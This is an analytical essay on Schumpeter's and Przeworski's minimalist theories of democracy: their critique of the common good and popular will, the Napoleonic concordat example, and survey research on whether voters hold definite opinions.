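# Minimalist and competitive-elite theories of democracy: Schumpeter, Przeworski and the denial of a popular will

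## The classical doctrine and the minimalist alternative

Minimalist theories of democracy count a regime as democratic if citizens choose their rulers, and can remove them, in competitive elections. A country can qualify without equality, wide participation or wise policy, though all of these may be worth having. The two writers most closely associated with this view are Joseph Schumpeter (1883–1950), an Austrian-born economist, and Adam Przeworski, a Polish-born political scientist at New York University. Both deny that an election reveals a will of the people.

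Most of Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) concerns the two economic systems. In the preface, which Democracy Paradox's *Joseph Schumpeter* (2020) quotes, he explained that democracy "forced its way" into the book because he could not say how socialism relates to democratic government without analysing the latter. He wrote the text in the late 1930s and, as Elliott (1994) points out in *Joseph A. Schumpeter and the Theory of Democracy*, left it almost unchanged in later editions. He proposed a competitive-elite theory, in which would-be leaders compete for votes and the winners then decide policy themselves. "Elite" here means the people who hold office or seriously compete for it, whether or not they are better than anyone else, and Schumpeter doubted that they were. Piano, in *What is "Schumpeterianism" anyway?*, examines his remarks on intellectuals and politicians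 and finds at least as much disdain for them as for ordinary voters.

Przeworski kept Schumpeter's definition of democracy but defended democracy on different grounds. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), he argued that elections are worth defending because they let groups with lasting conflicts change governments without bloodshed. He told the podcast In Pursuit of Development that his main influences were the Austrian constitutional lawyer Hans Kelsen and Schumpeter's 1942 book.

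### The doctrine Schumpeter attacked

Both men were arguing against an older picture, which Schumpeter named the classical doctrine. As Schumpeter (1942), in *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, words it, the democratic method is the arrangement "which realizes the common good by making the people itself decide issues", and the people decides by electing individuals who then meet "to carry out its will". He took this to involve at least five assumptions:

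1. There is a common good, simple to define, which rational argument can bring every normal person to see.
2. It implies a definite answer to every political question, so that any measure is either good or bad.
3. Because everyone agrees on it in principle, there is also a common will, the will of all reasonable individuals, and it matches the common good exactly.
4. Each citizen knows his or her own mind and takes an active, responsible part in public affairs.
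5. Representatives carry out the common will and add nothing of their own.

The classical doctrine can accommodate parliaments and experts. Citizens of a large country cannot all confer on every issue, so they appoint an assembly as their committee, and it appoints smaller committees, including the cabinet. A specialist serves the people as a doctor serves a patient who wants to get well. The doctrine has more difficulty explaining opposition, because if the common good is plain to see, those who resist it must be ignorant, stupid or selfish, or else they share the goal and disagree only about how fast to approach it.

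Schumpeter granted that if all this were true, hardly anyone would want another system, and the only remaining problem would be how to establish democracy. But he read the assumptions as factual claims that each needed proof, and he thought they were much easier to disprove than to prove.

Probably no single philosopher held the classical doctrine. The political theorist David Held called it "a curious amalgam of theories". Ingham (2016), who quotes Held in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, identifies the ingredients as some Rousseau and a bit of Bentham, and reports general agreement that Schumpeter's target is largely mythical. The two parts do not fit together well. The doctrine takes the idea of a general will directed at the common good from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the eighteenth-century Genevan philosopher, but he held that a people cannot hand its will over to representatives.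 Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, judged policies by the happiness they produce, and he and his followers built the public interest out of the interests of separate individuals. Someone could reject the combination and still accept much of what either author wrote.

The charge that Schumpeter attacked a straw man is still weaker than it looks, because he was describing a public creed at least as much as a theory in books. He says that the doctrine survives in the hearts of the people "and in the official language of governments", and he observes in a footnote that, officially, a cabinet minister holds office to see that the will of the people prevails in his department. Millions of people can believe such a creed even if no theorist ever set it out. Ingham adds in his defence that Schumpeter drops the Rousseau-Bentham mixture after a few paragraphs and turns to a "more realistic"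 popular will, one that depends only on the opinions citizens actually have. Most of the chapter is about that second idea, which many people have held.

Schumpeter also explained why the classical doctrine lasted. It drew support from Christianity, in which every soul counts equally. Nations such as the United States associated its phrases with events they were proud of, above all the War of Independence. Politicians like it because it flatters voters and lets them crush opponents in the people's name. And in some places it is close to true. He thought Switzerland was one, a country of peasants with so little to quarrel about that an overwhelming majority could understand the issues and agree on them, but he added that the doctrine fits there because "there are no great decisions to be made".

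### Mosca, Pareto, Michels and Weber

Around 1900 Gaetano Mosca, Vilfredo Pareto and Robert Michels gave social science the terms "ruling class" and "elite". Progressive Geographies' *Hugo Drochon, Elites and Democracy* (2025), a notice of Drochon's book, traces the usual line from them to Schumpeter and the American political scientist Robert Dahl. Mosca held that an organised minority rules in every society, and Pareto that history is a succession of such minorities. Michels studied how the leaders of political parties become irremovable. The German sociologist Max Weber, who influenced Michels, valued parliaments largely as places where leaders prove themselves. This lineage is disputed. Jackson (2025), in *Modern Machiavellians Reconsidered*, reviews Natasha Piano's book *Democratic Elitism*, which presents Mosca and Pareto as critics of rule by the rich who warned against confusing elections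 with democracy. On her account, Schumpeter urged his readers to equate the two, and Przeworski later helped to make that view a consensus. Jackson finds her case convincing. If it is right, the minimalists adopted the Italians' view that minorities rule without their warning about elections.

### Counting preferences and giving reasons

Textbooks often group minimalist theories under the broader aggregative conception, which holds that democracy combines people's existing preferences into a decision, usually by counting votes. The main rival to this conception is the deliberative one, which holds that democratic decisions are legitimate when they result from public reasoning among equals.

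Suppose a town must decide whether to build a road that six hundred voters want and four hundred oppose. The simplest aggregative answer is to hold a vote and build the road, and nobody has to explain their vote. A more technical answer is to have officials weigh the preferences. If the road is worth $50 to each supporter and costs each opponent $100 in noise and lost land, the gains come to $30,000 and the losses to $40,000, so the town should not build it. The two aggregative methods can thus give different answers for the same town, but both take the preferences as given.

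A deliberative theorist would ask the six hundred to justify their road before they get it. Gutmann and Thompson (2004), in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, require that citizens and their representatives justify decisions to one another with reasons that others can understand and accept, that the process ends in a binding decision, and that the decision stays open to challenge. "Ambulances will reach the hospital sooner" might meet that standard, but "It will raise the price of my field" does not, at least not by itself. During the argument, some people may change their minds, or somebody may propose a route that was not on the ballot. If they still disagree, they vote.

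That last step helps explain why deliberative theorists use the minimalists as their baseline. Gutmann and Thompson concede that deliberation has no procedure of its own for closing a dispute and has to borrow one, most notably voting. Both sides therefore keep elections and majority rule, and the minimalist picture is roughly democracy without the duty to give reasons. When Gutmann and Thompson describe aggregative elections, they borrow Schumpeter's phrase about a competitive struggle for votes and compare candidates with products and campaigns with advertising. They use this comparison to say what deliberation is supposed to add. The division also follows a split between academic fields. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, notes that normative theorists have stressed discussion while formal theorists have mostly studied how to combine preferences.

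They object that aggregation takes existing preferences and the existing distribution of power as given, and gives citizens no way to question the counting method itself. Their evidence comes from Oregon, which had to ration publicly funded health care in the early 1990s. A state commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by costs and benefits, and placed capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and revised the list, and most observers thought the new one better. Once legislators saw which treatments the budget would cut, they found more money. The example is good but mixed, because the poor patients most affected by the rationing were largely missing from the discussions, and the legislature settled the remaining disagreements by majority vote. A single case also can't show how much of the improvement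 came from reasoning and how much from officials noticing that voters were angry.

The aggregative label fits Schumpeter badly, however. *Individualism versus Individuality*, a chapter on the political "market", credits him with a model in which institutions satisfy people's private wants as fully as possible. That model requires wants that exist before politicians influence them. Schumpeter thought that on most national questions politicians and interest groups produce the opinions they then claim to obey. He called the result a manufactured will, "the product and not the motive power of the political process". He accepted that some group demands are genuine, such as the wish of the unemployed for benefits, but thought even these can lie dormant for decades until a leader takes them up. Piano notes that Jeffrey Green, another political theorist, rejects the market reading because Schumpeter's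 voters are not independent consumers. Comparing politics with a market is still fair if the comparison allows for how much politicians shape what voters want.

Przeworski is closer to the aggregative view, because he starts from conflicts of interest and value that exist before anyone votes and persist after discussion. Yet he too denies that voting reveals "a unique collective will". In the example of the town and the road, a simple aggregative theorist would say that the vote shows what the town prefers. Schumpeter would ask who persuaded the six hundred supporters that they wanted a road. For Przeworski, the four hundred opponents have lost, and what matters is that they can try to win the council at the next election.

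### Definition, description and evaluation

Much of the dispute over minimalism comes from failing to distinguish between a definition of democracy, a description of how it works and a judgment of its value.

The statement that a regime is democratic if citizens can choose and remove their rulers is a definition. Discoveries about voters could not refute it, but it would be a poor definition if it sorted countries badly or if nobody could apply it. Schumpeter recommends his own version partly because the presence of electoral competition is "in most cases easy to verify". The claim that leaders shape opinion and voters merely choose between leaders is a description, so evidence can count against it. People can also draw conclusions from it that do not follow. Ingham, for example, accepts nearly everything Schumpeter says about ignorant and suggestible voters but still argues that the people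 may have some control over policy.

Readers of Schumpeter disagree about whether he was recommending a form of democracy or only describing one. He wrote of democracy as a method that one can discuss "like a steam engine or a disinfectant", and in a passage reprinted in Harper's (2010), *Schumpeter–Standing for Convictions in a Democracy*, he says that rational allegiance to it depends on the condition of the society. Higley (2012), in *Democratic Elitism and Western Political Thought*, follows him in treating democracy as a means that serves liberal ends in some circumstances and not in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, presents him as arguing that a formal democracy of competing elites is desirable and that a more ambitious, egalitarian one is dangerous. Ingham accepts Schumpeter's claim to be describing democracy, at least for the sake of argument.

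The text gives some support to both readings, but Schumpeter does slip from describing into prescribing. When a burst of public anger brings down a minister, he makes a factual claim by calling the event exceptional, then a prescriptive one by calling it "contrary to the spirit of the democratic method". Medearis (1998) offers a possible reason in *Democracy in Joseph Schumpeter's Political and Social Thought*. He finds that Schumpeter had a second account of democracy besides the one that treats it as a method. In this second account, democracy is a historical tendency that could transform society in ways Schumpeter deplored.

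Przeworski is more careful to separate the definition of democracy from value judgments and empirical claims. He complains of writers who say "unless democracy is x" and leave the sentence unfinished. They may mean that a system without x does not deserve the name, which he regards as a value judgment presented as a definition. Or they may mean that democracy without x will collapse, which requires evidence. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, Przeworski (2024) applies the same distinction to a French immigration law that restricts the rights of noncitizens already in the country and that more than 70 percent of survey respondents supported. He calls the law racist and repulsive, but it is democratic by the minimalist criterion because a freely elected parliament passed it by the established procedure.

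He writes in the same essay that all definitions of democracy have normative connotations, and he locates the value of his own in citizens' ability to choose governments. That seems right, because deciding what counts as democracy is partly deciding what one will defend under that name. But the questions remain separate. A person can accept the minimalist definition, think Schumpeter badly wrong about voters, and believe that elections in a very unequal country are worth much less than Przeworski supposes.

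## Why there may be no single common good

Everything in the classical doctrine depends on its assumption of a common good, and Schumpeter attacked that first. His case in *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy* takes little more than a page, and its three steps break down into these premises and conclusions:

1. People and groups mean different things by the common good. Some of these differences concern ultimate values, "our conceptions of what life and what society should be", and logic cannot settle those.
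2. Therefore no single common good exists that everyone accepts or could be argued into accepting.
3. Even if everyone did accept one end, they would still disagree about which measures serve it, and this could divide them almost as badly as a dispute about ends.
4. A will of the people, in the classical sense, exists only if individual wills converge on a common good that everyone can discern.
5. Therefore no will of the people exists in that sense.

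The claim about measures is a fallback, for readers who think that a society can agree on an end after all.

### Ultimate values

Schumpeter illustrates a clash of values with two groups of Americans. One wants the country to arm itself and fight for what it thinks right all over the globe, and the other wants it to work out its own problems. He says compromise between them "could only maim and degrade" the values at stake. This is not a very good example, because the second group believes that if the country minds its own affairs, that is "the only way it can serve humanity". The two groups may therefore want much the same thing and disagree about how to get it, which is partly a question of fact. The persecution of heretics, which he mentions a few pages later, is a better example. Someone who thinks false belief must be stamped out and someone who thinks conscience must be free could agree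 on every observable fact and still be opposed.

Logic alone cannot give anyone values, but people who argue about values also point out inconsistencies and consequences that the other side had missed, and sometimes someone changes their mind. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whom Chappell (2008) quotes, complains that modern societies have no institution where ordinary people can reason their way to a "common mind" about rival ways of life. If he is right, people may fail to agree because they have not had a proper chance to reason together. Chappell replies that no earlier society was much better at this, including classical Athens. His reply gives Schumpeter some support, but a long record of failure cannot prove that no argument would ever succeed.

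Even if the disagreement is permanent, it does not follow that there is no common good. People disagreed for centuries about the cause of plague, but it still had one. Rousseau took a similar view of politics in *The Social Contract*. He separated the will of all, a sum of private interests, from the general will, which considers only the common interest, and he thought that we always want our own good but "do not always see what that is". If he was right, a divided electorate may simply contain many people who are mistaken.

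Schumpeter denies that there is a common good "that all people could agree on or be made to agree on" by rational argument. This leaves open the possibility of a common good that nobody, or only a few people, can identify. But such a good would be useless to the classical doctrine, which requires ordinary citizens to recognise it. Anyone who appeals to a hidden common good must also explain who will find it and how the rest of us could check. Disagreement therefore doesn't rule out a common good, but if it goes deep enough, it prevents any such good from playing the role the classical doctrine gives it. Schumpeter needs to show only this, though he sometimes writes as if he had proved more.

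Disagreement runs deeper in some societies than in others. Besides Switzerland, Schumpeter allowed that the classical doctrine seemed to fit the United States before the First World War, even though it was a large and varied country with great issues to decide. Elliott reports that he thought favourable conditions, such as the chance to exploit a rich environment, had made its politics less bitter. Schumpeter saw mature capitalism differently, for reasons Elliott collects from several of his writings. It produces a labour movement, a new middle class of clerks whose outlook differs from that of both workers and big owners, and a public that judges the system by present unemployment and insecurity and gives it little credit for long-run growth. These are conflicts of interest at least as much as conflicts of ultimate value. They make his conclusion more plausible for an industrial country,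 but they also make it a claim about particular societies, which might not hold in a simple or lucky one.

Schumpeter's economics may have given him another reason to doubt that there is a single common good. Körösényi (2011), in *Innovative leadership and the politics of disequilibrium*, points out that in the standard model of perfect competition a market tends towards an equilibrium, which economists could identify with the common good. In Schumpeter's economics, entrepreneurs keep disrupting that equilibrium. They introduce new products and teach consumers to want them, and the resulting progress also brings recessions, so nobody can deduce from present tastes and techniques where the economy is heading. By the same reasoning, even if citizens agreed on everything today, innovation would soon change the world they had agreed about. This connection is Körösényi's reconstruction. Schumpeter's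 chapter does not make the argument, although a footnote comes close by remarking that any maximum of satisfaction is relative to "given situations and valuations".

### Agreed ends and disputed measures

Schumpeter thought politics would go on much as before even if everyone accepted a single end, such as the utilitarians' maximum of economic satisfaction. Everyone might want health, he says, "yet people would still disagree on vaccination and vasectomy". Similarly, Elliott adds, a public can want health-care reform without agreeing on what the reform should contain.

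The vaccination example is less simple than Schumpeter makes it. If people disagree about whether a vaccine works, evidence can in principle settle the dispute, as a defender of the classical doctrine will reply. If they agree that it works but disagree about whether the state may compel anyone to have it, they care about something besides health, and the dispute is about values again. Neither dispute shows that people who agree on a single end and on the facts can still disagree about policy.

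Schumpeter's better example, which he mentions only in passing, is the weighing of present against future satisfactions. Suppose one policy yields 100 units of satisfaction now and 100 in twenty years, while another yields 80 now and 130 in twenty years. A citizen who counts all satisfactions alike prefers the second policy, by 210 to 200. A citizen who counts the later ones at 60 percent prefers the first, by 160 to 158. The two citizens share the same aim and believe the same forecasts, but they will vote differently. A strict utilitarian could insist that satisfactions count equally whenever they occur, but that is a further value judgment, which people can reject while accepting the general aim. Schumpeter thought that even the choice between socialism and capitalism would remain open if every citizen became a utilitarian.

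Nearly everyone shares some basic interests, and these rule out some policies. Practically all the residents of a town want clean drinking water, so they could fairly say that an official who let a factory dump arsenic upstream had acted against the common good. To that extent Schumpeter overstated his case. But the town must also decide whether to remove 95 percent of some contaminant or pay three times as much to remove 99 percent, whether the factory or the taxpayers should bear the cost, and whether the money would do more good in the school. The shared desire for clean water doesn't settle these questions. Shared interests narrow the range of acceptable policies, sometimes by a lot, but people fight elections over the choices that remain. The classical doctrine requires much more, because it holds that the common good determines whether every measure is good or bad.

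### What happens to the will of the people

Schumpeter turns last to the popular will. He observes that the utilitarians did not believe in a "soul of the people" with a will of its own, so something had to unite the separate wills of individuals. The common good was supposed to do that and to give people a reason to respect the result. Without a common good, an election still has an outcome, but the outcome will achieve a definite aim only by chance, and nobody can defend it as good for all. Anyone defending the outcome would have to trust democratic procedures whatever their results, which Schumpeter thought hard to do.

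This argument works only against the utilitarian idea of a popular will. The "more realistic" popular will requires only that people want the same thing, which they can do whether or not it is good for them. Schumpeter concedes this, but he would prefer people to give up the term, because anyone who keeps it tends to bless ordinary election results "with oil taken from eighteenth-century jars". The realistic version faces separate objections. Voters may lack definite opinions, and even definite opinions may combine into a majority cycle, in which no option beats all the others.

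*Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter* also finds Schumpeter's critique of the common will and the common good persuasive, because people's preferences are too messy and too easy to manipulate for mass democracy to promote those ideals as he defines them. But it does not accept that the people therefore have no control over government, since democracy can also include constitutional limits and ways to contest what a government does.

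### Napoleon's settlement with the Church

Schumpeter also argues that even if every citizen had definite wishes and acted on them rationally, a democratic decision might still give people something that none of them wants. He thinks a fair compromise is most likely when people disagree about an amount, such as how much to spend on unemployment relief when everybody favours spending something. When they disagree about a choice of kind, such as whether to go to war, the result may be "equally distasteful to all the people", and they might prefer the decision of a ruler who never consulted them.

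His example is the religious settlement that Napoleon made as First Consul, when he ruled as what Schumpeter calls a military dictator. The Revolution had left religious affairs in chaos. Napoleon's concordat with the pope in 1801 and the "organic articles" he added in 1802 gave religious worship some freedom while upholding the authority of the state. Schumpeter doubts that a democracy could have reached this settlement. Hostility to the Church extended well beyond the defeated Jacobins, and leaders of that camp could not have conceded so much. Catholic feeling was rising, and leaders who depended on it could not have stopped where Napoleon did. Nor could they have dealt so firmly with the pope, who would have seen which way things were moving and had no reason to give in. The peasants wanted their priests and processions, but they feared that powerful bishops would threaten the Revolution's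 land settlement. The result would probably have been deadlock. Napoleon could settle the matter because groups that could not yield of their own accord were willing to accept the same terms when he imposed them.

This is Schumpeter's own account, and his evidence that the French were satisfied is weak. He infers it from the class structure of the time and from the popularity of the regime as a whole, which people may have liked for other reasons. People living under a military dictatorship also have reason to hide their complaints. And if leaders manufacture public opinion, as he believed, approval of the settlement after 1802 is poor evidence of what people had wanted before it. He says that Napoleon usually tried to do what he "conceived the people wanted or needed", but Napoleon could have misjudged either.

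If we grant him the history, the example presupposes some fact about what the French wanted. Schumpeter himself says that if anything ever justified the belief that a people wants something definite, this arrangement is one of the best instances. But that fact can be modest. Suppose the anticlericals ranked a suppressed Church first, the concordat second and a fully restored Church last, while militant Catholics had the opposite ranking and the peasants put the concordat first. Schumpeter gives no such rankings, but they fit his story. The concordat is then nobody's worst outcome, and most people can accept it, although two of the three groups would have preferred something else. A settlement can therefore be widely acceptable without being the object of a common will.

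These rankings also make Schumpeter's conclusion harder to defend. If no group had a majority, the concordat would have won a straight vote against either alternative, because Catholics and peasants would have preferred it to suppression, and anticlericals and peasants would have preferred it to full restoration. The difficulty lay with leaders who would have lost their followers by offering a compromise, and with a pope who would have bargained harder against them; it need not have lain in the voting itself. The settlement was also largely about how much freedom to allow religion, and Schumpeter himself says that compromise has its best chance on questions of amount. He may well be right that an elected assembly would have failed to reach a settlement. But most of the French could have accepted the terms it would have failed to reach, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had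 no common interest in the matter.

### Mackie's charge of self-refutation

Schumpeter denies that an individual will, a common will or a common good is essential to democracy, but the political theorist Gerry Mackie thinks that he, or anyone else, has to assume all three in the course of denying them. Mackie concludes that competitive elections are necessary for democracy but not sufficient, and that an adequate definition must refer to the common will and the common good. A student blog post, *Schumpter's Leadership Democracy*, quotes his summary of Schumpeter's position, which is that there is usually no popular will or common good, and that where there is, autocracy often realises both better. The second half of that summary fits the Napoleon example, and it makes sense only if a popular will and a common good sometimes exist.

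Piano finds a similar slip in Schumpeter, who writes, shortly after dismissing the people's will, that politicians can fool the people step by step into something they do not want. A people must have wants to be fooled in this way. She thinks he is denying that the electorate can act on its will under present governments more than that it has one.

If Schumpeter meant that no popular will ever exists, his own examples refute him. Ingham argues that he cannot have meant this, because he also says that politicians create the people's will, which they could not do if it never existed. Schumpeter could consistently hold that a popular will is inessential to democracy but sometimes present in one.

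The charge has more force against the claim that there is no common good. Schumpeter could reply that the concordat was not a good on which rational argument would have united the French, since they accepted it only when someone imposed it. He could add that he was borrowing his opponents' standard, because he ends the passage by saying that *if* the test of government for the people is whether it satisfies them in the long run, government by the people will often fail it. These replies remove the contradiction. But Schumpeter also asserts in his own voice that Napoleon settled the question "reasonably" and allowed the right amount of freedom, and he never explains what makes a settlement reasonable for people who disagree about ultimate values. Mackie is right that Schumpeter relies on some such standard.

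### Conflict after argument, and peace

Przeworski's case against the common good is simpler. He consigns the belief in a basic harmony of interests to a "Museum of Eighteenth-century Thought". If such harmony existed, he says, it would hardly matter that citizens elect their rulers. Voting would save time, and majority rule would be a convenient way to identify what everyone should have agreed to anyway. He accepts that conflict can soften when class divisions cut across religious ones, when people with different values agree on practical arrangements, or when public discussion moderates opinions, though discussion may also harden them. Yet after the parties have formed their coalitions and run out of arguments, "conflicts remain". A vote then forces some people to act against their own reasons, and the number of votes authorises that force, however good or bad the reasons were.

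This argument needs no theory of ultimate values. It holds even if debate could in principle bring everyone together, so long as in practice debate stops before everyone agrees. Rousseau's unseen common interest does not answer the argument, since the losers who fail to see that interest will still have lost. Przeworski does simplify in one respect, because real legislatures vote to a timetable, usually long before anyone has exhausted the arguments. Another month of talk might have resolved some of the remaining conflict, though it is hard to believe it would have resolved all of it.

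But Przeworski's defence of elections starts from something he takes "as obvious", that "we want to avoid bloodshed". If "we" means everyone, avoiding bloodshed looks very like a common good, and Przeworski too would seem to fit Mackie's claim that anyone who denies a common good must assume one.

Peace falls short of a common good in the classical sense, because many reasonable people put justice, faith or national independence above it. Przeworski allows for such people in a footnote, where he explains that he is not arguing against Locke that violence is never justified, only that a system which systematically avoids violence is preferable to one that does not. His explanation of why elections keep the peace also does not require anyone to value peace as a shared end. Each side holds back because it expects to do better by waiting for its turn in office than by fighting, and a party leader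 indifferent to his opponents' lives could reason in the same way. If one side expected to win a war with few losses, peace would no longer serve its interest.

Przeworski does rely on a minimal common good when he judges that elections are *worth defending*. A party strong enough to win by force needs a reason to prefer ballots, and the reason he offers is that killing is bad. Citizens who accept this have grounds to prefer some peaceful procedure to civil war, even if they still disagree about taxes, religion and immigration. Schumpeter's point that people can share an end and dispute the measures applies to peace as much as to health. They can even dispute which procedure to use, since a dictator can also bring peace. By Schumpeter's account, the concordat that Napoleon imposed as dictator brought peace "to millions of hearts". Someone who wants only peace could therefore accept a capable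 autocrat, so Przeworski needs a separate argument that an autocrat could not be relied on to keep the peace.

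## Whether voters have definite and independent opinions

Schumpeter thought that even the "more realistic" popular will, which depends only on what individual citizens want, requires too much of them. In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy* he writes that citizens must know definitely what they stand for, interpret correctly the facts they can see for themselves, sift what others tell them about the rest, and draw clear conclusions about particular issues. They must also do this independently of pressure groups and propaganda, because an opinion imposed on voters cannot be the starting point of the democratic process.

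Whether citizens meet these conditions is a factual question. Schumpeter says that only "a laborious appraisal of a maze of conflicting evidence" could answer it, but he did not carry one out. His chapter offers some crowd psychology, remarks on advertising and many shrewd observations, which Ingham describes as "personal impressions and armchair speculations". Political scientists have since collected much of the missing evidence, and it supports some of his claims much better than others.

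### From the household to the nation

Schumpeter thought that people have definite wants, and act on them sensibly, in matters close to their own lives. Today's shoe buyer knows what kind she wants, even though shoemakers' advertising may have helped to create the desire for shoes. Years of wearing good and bad shoes have corrected most of her mistakes. He added that a want can be genuine even if an observer finds it silly. A factory girl who spends her wages on finery may be acting rationally, since finery may be all she craves.

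The same holds for a person's family, business, hobbies, church, trade union and neighbourhood. Familiarity does not guarantee good sense even there. Until the end of the eighteenth century, doctors did almost nothing to keep patients with measles or smallpox away from other people, although they could see evidence that the diseases were infectious. But in this narrow field people have wants of their own and feel the effects of what they do.

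People have a slightly weaker grasp of local politics than of their own affairs. Schumpeter describes a respectable man who shrugs at practices in the town hall that he would rather die than tolerate in his own office. Still, running a town is something like running a business, so a grocer or a workman can have a defensible view about street cleaning. Some national questions also affect voters closely enough to produce definite wants, especially questions about policies that bring them money directly, such as protective tariffs. Voters respond to these promptly and rationally, but this gives the classical doctrine little support, because they are judging their own short-run gain and often misjudge even their own long-run interests.

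Schumpeter says that people lose their sense of reality on most national and international questions. They have phrases, wishes and grumbles, but not a will, by which he means the state of mind behind purposeful and responsible action. The typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. Bridge has a definite task and rules that impose discipline, and players soon suffer for their mistakes. A voter who misjudges a treaty may wait years for the consequences, which will be much the same however they voted.

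Schumpeter makes the same point by comparing how a lawyer reads a brief in the morning and a newspaper in the evening. The lawyer uses his years of training to test every statement in the brief. He could apply the same standards to the newspaper, but he has no professional reason to, and long arguments make him impatient. Schumpeter concludes that ignorance will persist however much good information is available, and that lectures and discussion groups achieve little. He finds the political ignorance of educated and successful people, if anything, more shocking than that of the uneducated.

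Egidi (2015), in *Schumpeter's picture of economic and political institutions*, connects this with later research on bounded rationality, the study of how people decide with limited knowledge and attention. In an essay on rationality written at about the time he started the book, Schumpeter treated thinking as a mixture of deliberate and automatic processes, in proportions that vary from one area of life to another. The psychology of expertise fits this picture fairly well. A chess master relies on some 50,000 memorized patterns, which don't help him judge a tax bill. On this reading, Schumpeter was describing something that happens to nearly everyone outside their own field.

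Even if Schumpeter is right that people's opinions become less definite as issues become more remote from their daily lives, how remote an issue is also depends on the citizen. Trade policy is close to a farmer who exports wheat, and a foreign war is close to a soldier's parents. A country could therefore have many people with definite opinions on each national question but hardly anyone with definite opinions on all of them.

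### Unstable answers to survey questions

The American political scientist Philip Converse reached a similar view in 1964 from survey evidence. Researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about 65 percent took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Converse had no repeated interviews with members of Congress, but he estimated from roll-call votes that about 90 percent of them would have stayed on the same side.

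Converse then looked at how the answers changed over three rounds of interviews. People's answers in the first round predicted their answers in the third as well as their second-round answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second-round answers should have predicted better. Converse explained this by dividing the public into people with fixed opinions and people with no opinion, who answered more or less at random. His model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in fields such as housing and electric power. It fitted the others less well, and he inferred that a small third group had really changed their minds.

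If 65 percent of people take the same side of a typical question twice and everyone without an opinion is guessing, the model implies that only 30 percent have a real opinion. Half of the other 70 percent, or 35 percent of everyone, would take the same side twice by luck. More than half of the people who looked consistent would therefore have been guessing.

Converse's results partly support Schumpeter's gradient. Answers about jobs and the treatment of black Americans were more stable than answers about foreign aid, and party loyalty was much more stable than any of them. But the least stable answers were to the domestic question about government and private business, which Converse thought was too abstract because it gave people no clue about who would gain. He also found that answers were much more stable among people who had raised the subject themselves elsewhere in the interview, which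 suggests that the electorate consists of many smaller publics, each attentive to its own issue.

In 1975 Christopher Achen, also an American political scientist, proposed another explanation of the same data. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion but the questions are vague. Someone who mildly favours foreign aid may say yes in one interview and no in the next, depending on how they read the wording that day. Such errors do not build up over time, so the first round of answers would again predict the third as well as the second round did. The pattern that led Converse to his model therefore does not show whether people who change their answers have no opinion or have one that the survey measures badly.

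In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) tried to reduce random error in survey answers by averaging many questions on the same broad subject. Suppose real opinions account for 30 percent of the variation in answers to a single question, and random error for 70 percent. If nobody changes their mind, answers to that question in two surveys will have a correlation of 0.30. Averaging ten such questions cuts the variation due to error to a tenth but preserves the variation due to real opinions, so the correlation rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.07), or about 0.81. In real surveys, they found that averaged answers about economic policy or moral issues were far more stable than single answers and, with enough questions, approached the stability of party loyalty. The averages also predicted presidential votes much better than single answers did.

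This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that voters' answers are mostly noise, but the rise in correlation does not by itself refute Converse. Suppose 30 percent of a population have firm views and answer all ten questions consistently, while the other 70 percent guess every time. The guesses largely cancel out, so the averages of people with firm views differ clearly from those of the guessers, and the correlation of the averages is again 0.81. The correlation for a whole population can therefore be high even when many people have no opinions, so one has to check whether averaging also makes the answers of people who know little about politics more stable.

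*Measurement error when surveying issue positions* also tried to measure the error, and found that on average 76 percent of the variation in answers was valid and 23 percent was random error. If opinions never changed, the same people's answers in two surveys would still correlate at about 0.76 with errors of that size, well above what Converse found for single issues. The comparison is rough because the questions and statistics differ, but it suggests that bad measurement may not explain all the instability he found.

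John Zaller, an American scholar of public opinion, offered a third possibility in a 1992 book. Zaller (2012) later listed "top-of-the-head attitudes" among the book's key ideas. On this account, people hold several conflicting considerations and answer a question from whichever comes to mind. A voter may want to help poor countries and also resent the cost. She has something to say about foreign aid, but even careful questioning will not uncover a decision about it, because she has not made one.

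Together, these studies support Schumpeter more often on particular measures than on general direction. He attacked the idea that the people hold "a definite and rational opinion about every individual question". Many voters consistently favour either more public spending or less, and this affects how they vote, but a government cannot infer from it which hospital to build or which tax to raise.

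### The indifferent autocrat

Ingham asks what would follow if Schumpeter were right about all of this. He reconstructs the argument from missing opinions in four lines:

- A1: Unless the people have a collective will about a policy issue, they do not control it.
- A2: They have a collective will about it only if each citizen has a will about it.
- A3: On most policy issues, the typical citizen has no will.
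- A4: Therefore the people do not have control over most policy issues.

Ingham grants the claims about citizens but rejects A1, the claim that control requires a will. He imagines an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank whenever he likes. The banker wants to keep his job, so he would adopt any monetary policy the autocrat asked for. The autocrat finds monetary policy boring and has no opinion about interest rates, but he still controls them because they would change if he wanted them to. Similarly, a rider who lets her horse choose the path is still in control if the horse would turn when she pulled the reins.

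Ingham defines popular control in the same way. The people control policy in some area if any given policy would be enacted if it were their collective will. They need never have such a will, but they must be capable of forming one. An autocrat in a coma controls nothing because he cannot form a will. Ingham usually takes the collective will to be the will of the majority, and he sets aside the problem of majority cycles.

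Ingham argues that this kind of control is worth having, even though it can seem thin, and gives the example of a conservative billionaire who buys a newspaper and leaves the editors alone. His ownership still matters, because he may start to take an interest in what they print. In the same way, even when the public is paying no attention, it matters whether the government could ignore it if it started to.

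Schumpeter has no obvious way to defend A1 against this, but rejecting A1 does not establish that the people have control, which they have only if officials would in fact give way. The autocrat can see what his banker does and dismiss him for it at once, whereas voters have to notice a decision, form a view, and make it count in an election about many other issues as well. Ingham says that he is analysing a concept. He mentions the fear of losing votes only as one mechanism that might make officials responsive, and whether it does is an empirical question.

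### How a will is manufactured

People without firm opinions are also easier to influence. Schumpeter thought that the typical citizen, when thinking carelessly about remote questions, will give in to prejudice or a burst of generous indignation even if nobody is trying to exploit him. But somebody usually is trying. Professional politicians, economic interests, idealists and people who simply enjoy managing political shows can all "fashion and, within very wide limits, even create the will of the people", producing what Schumpeter called a manufactured will.

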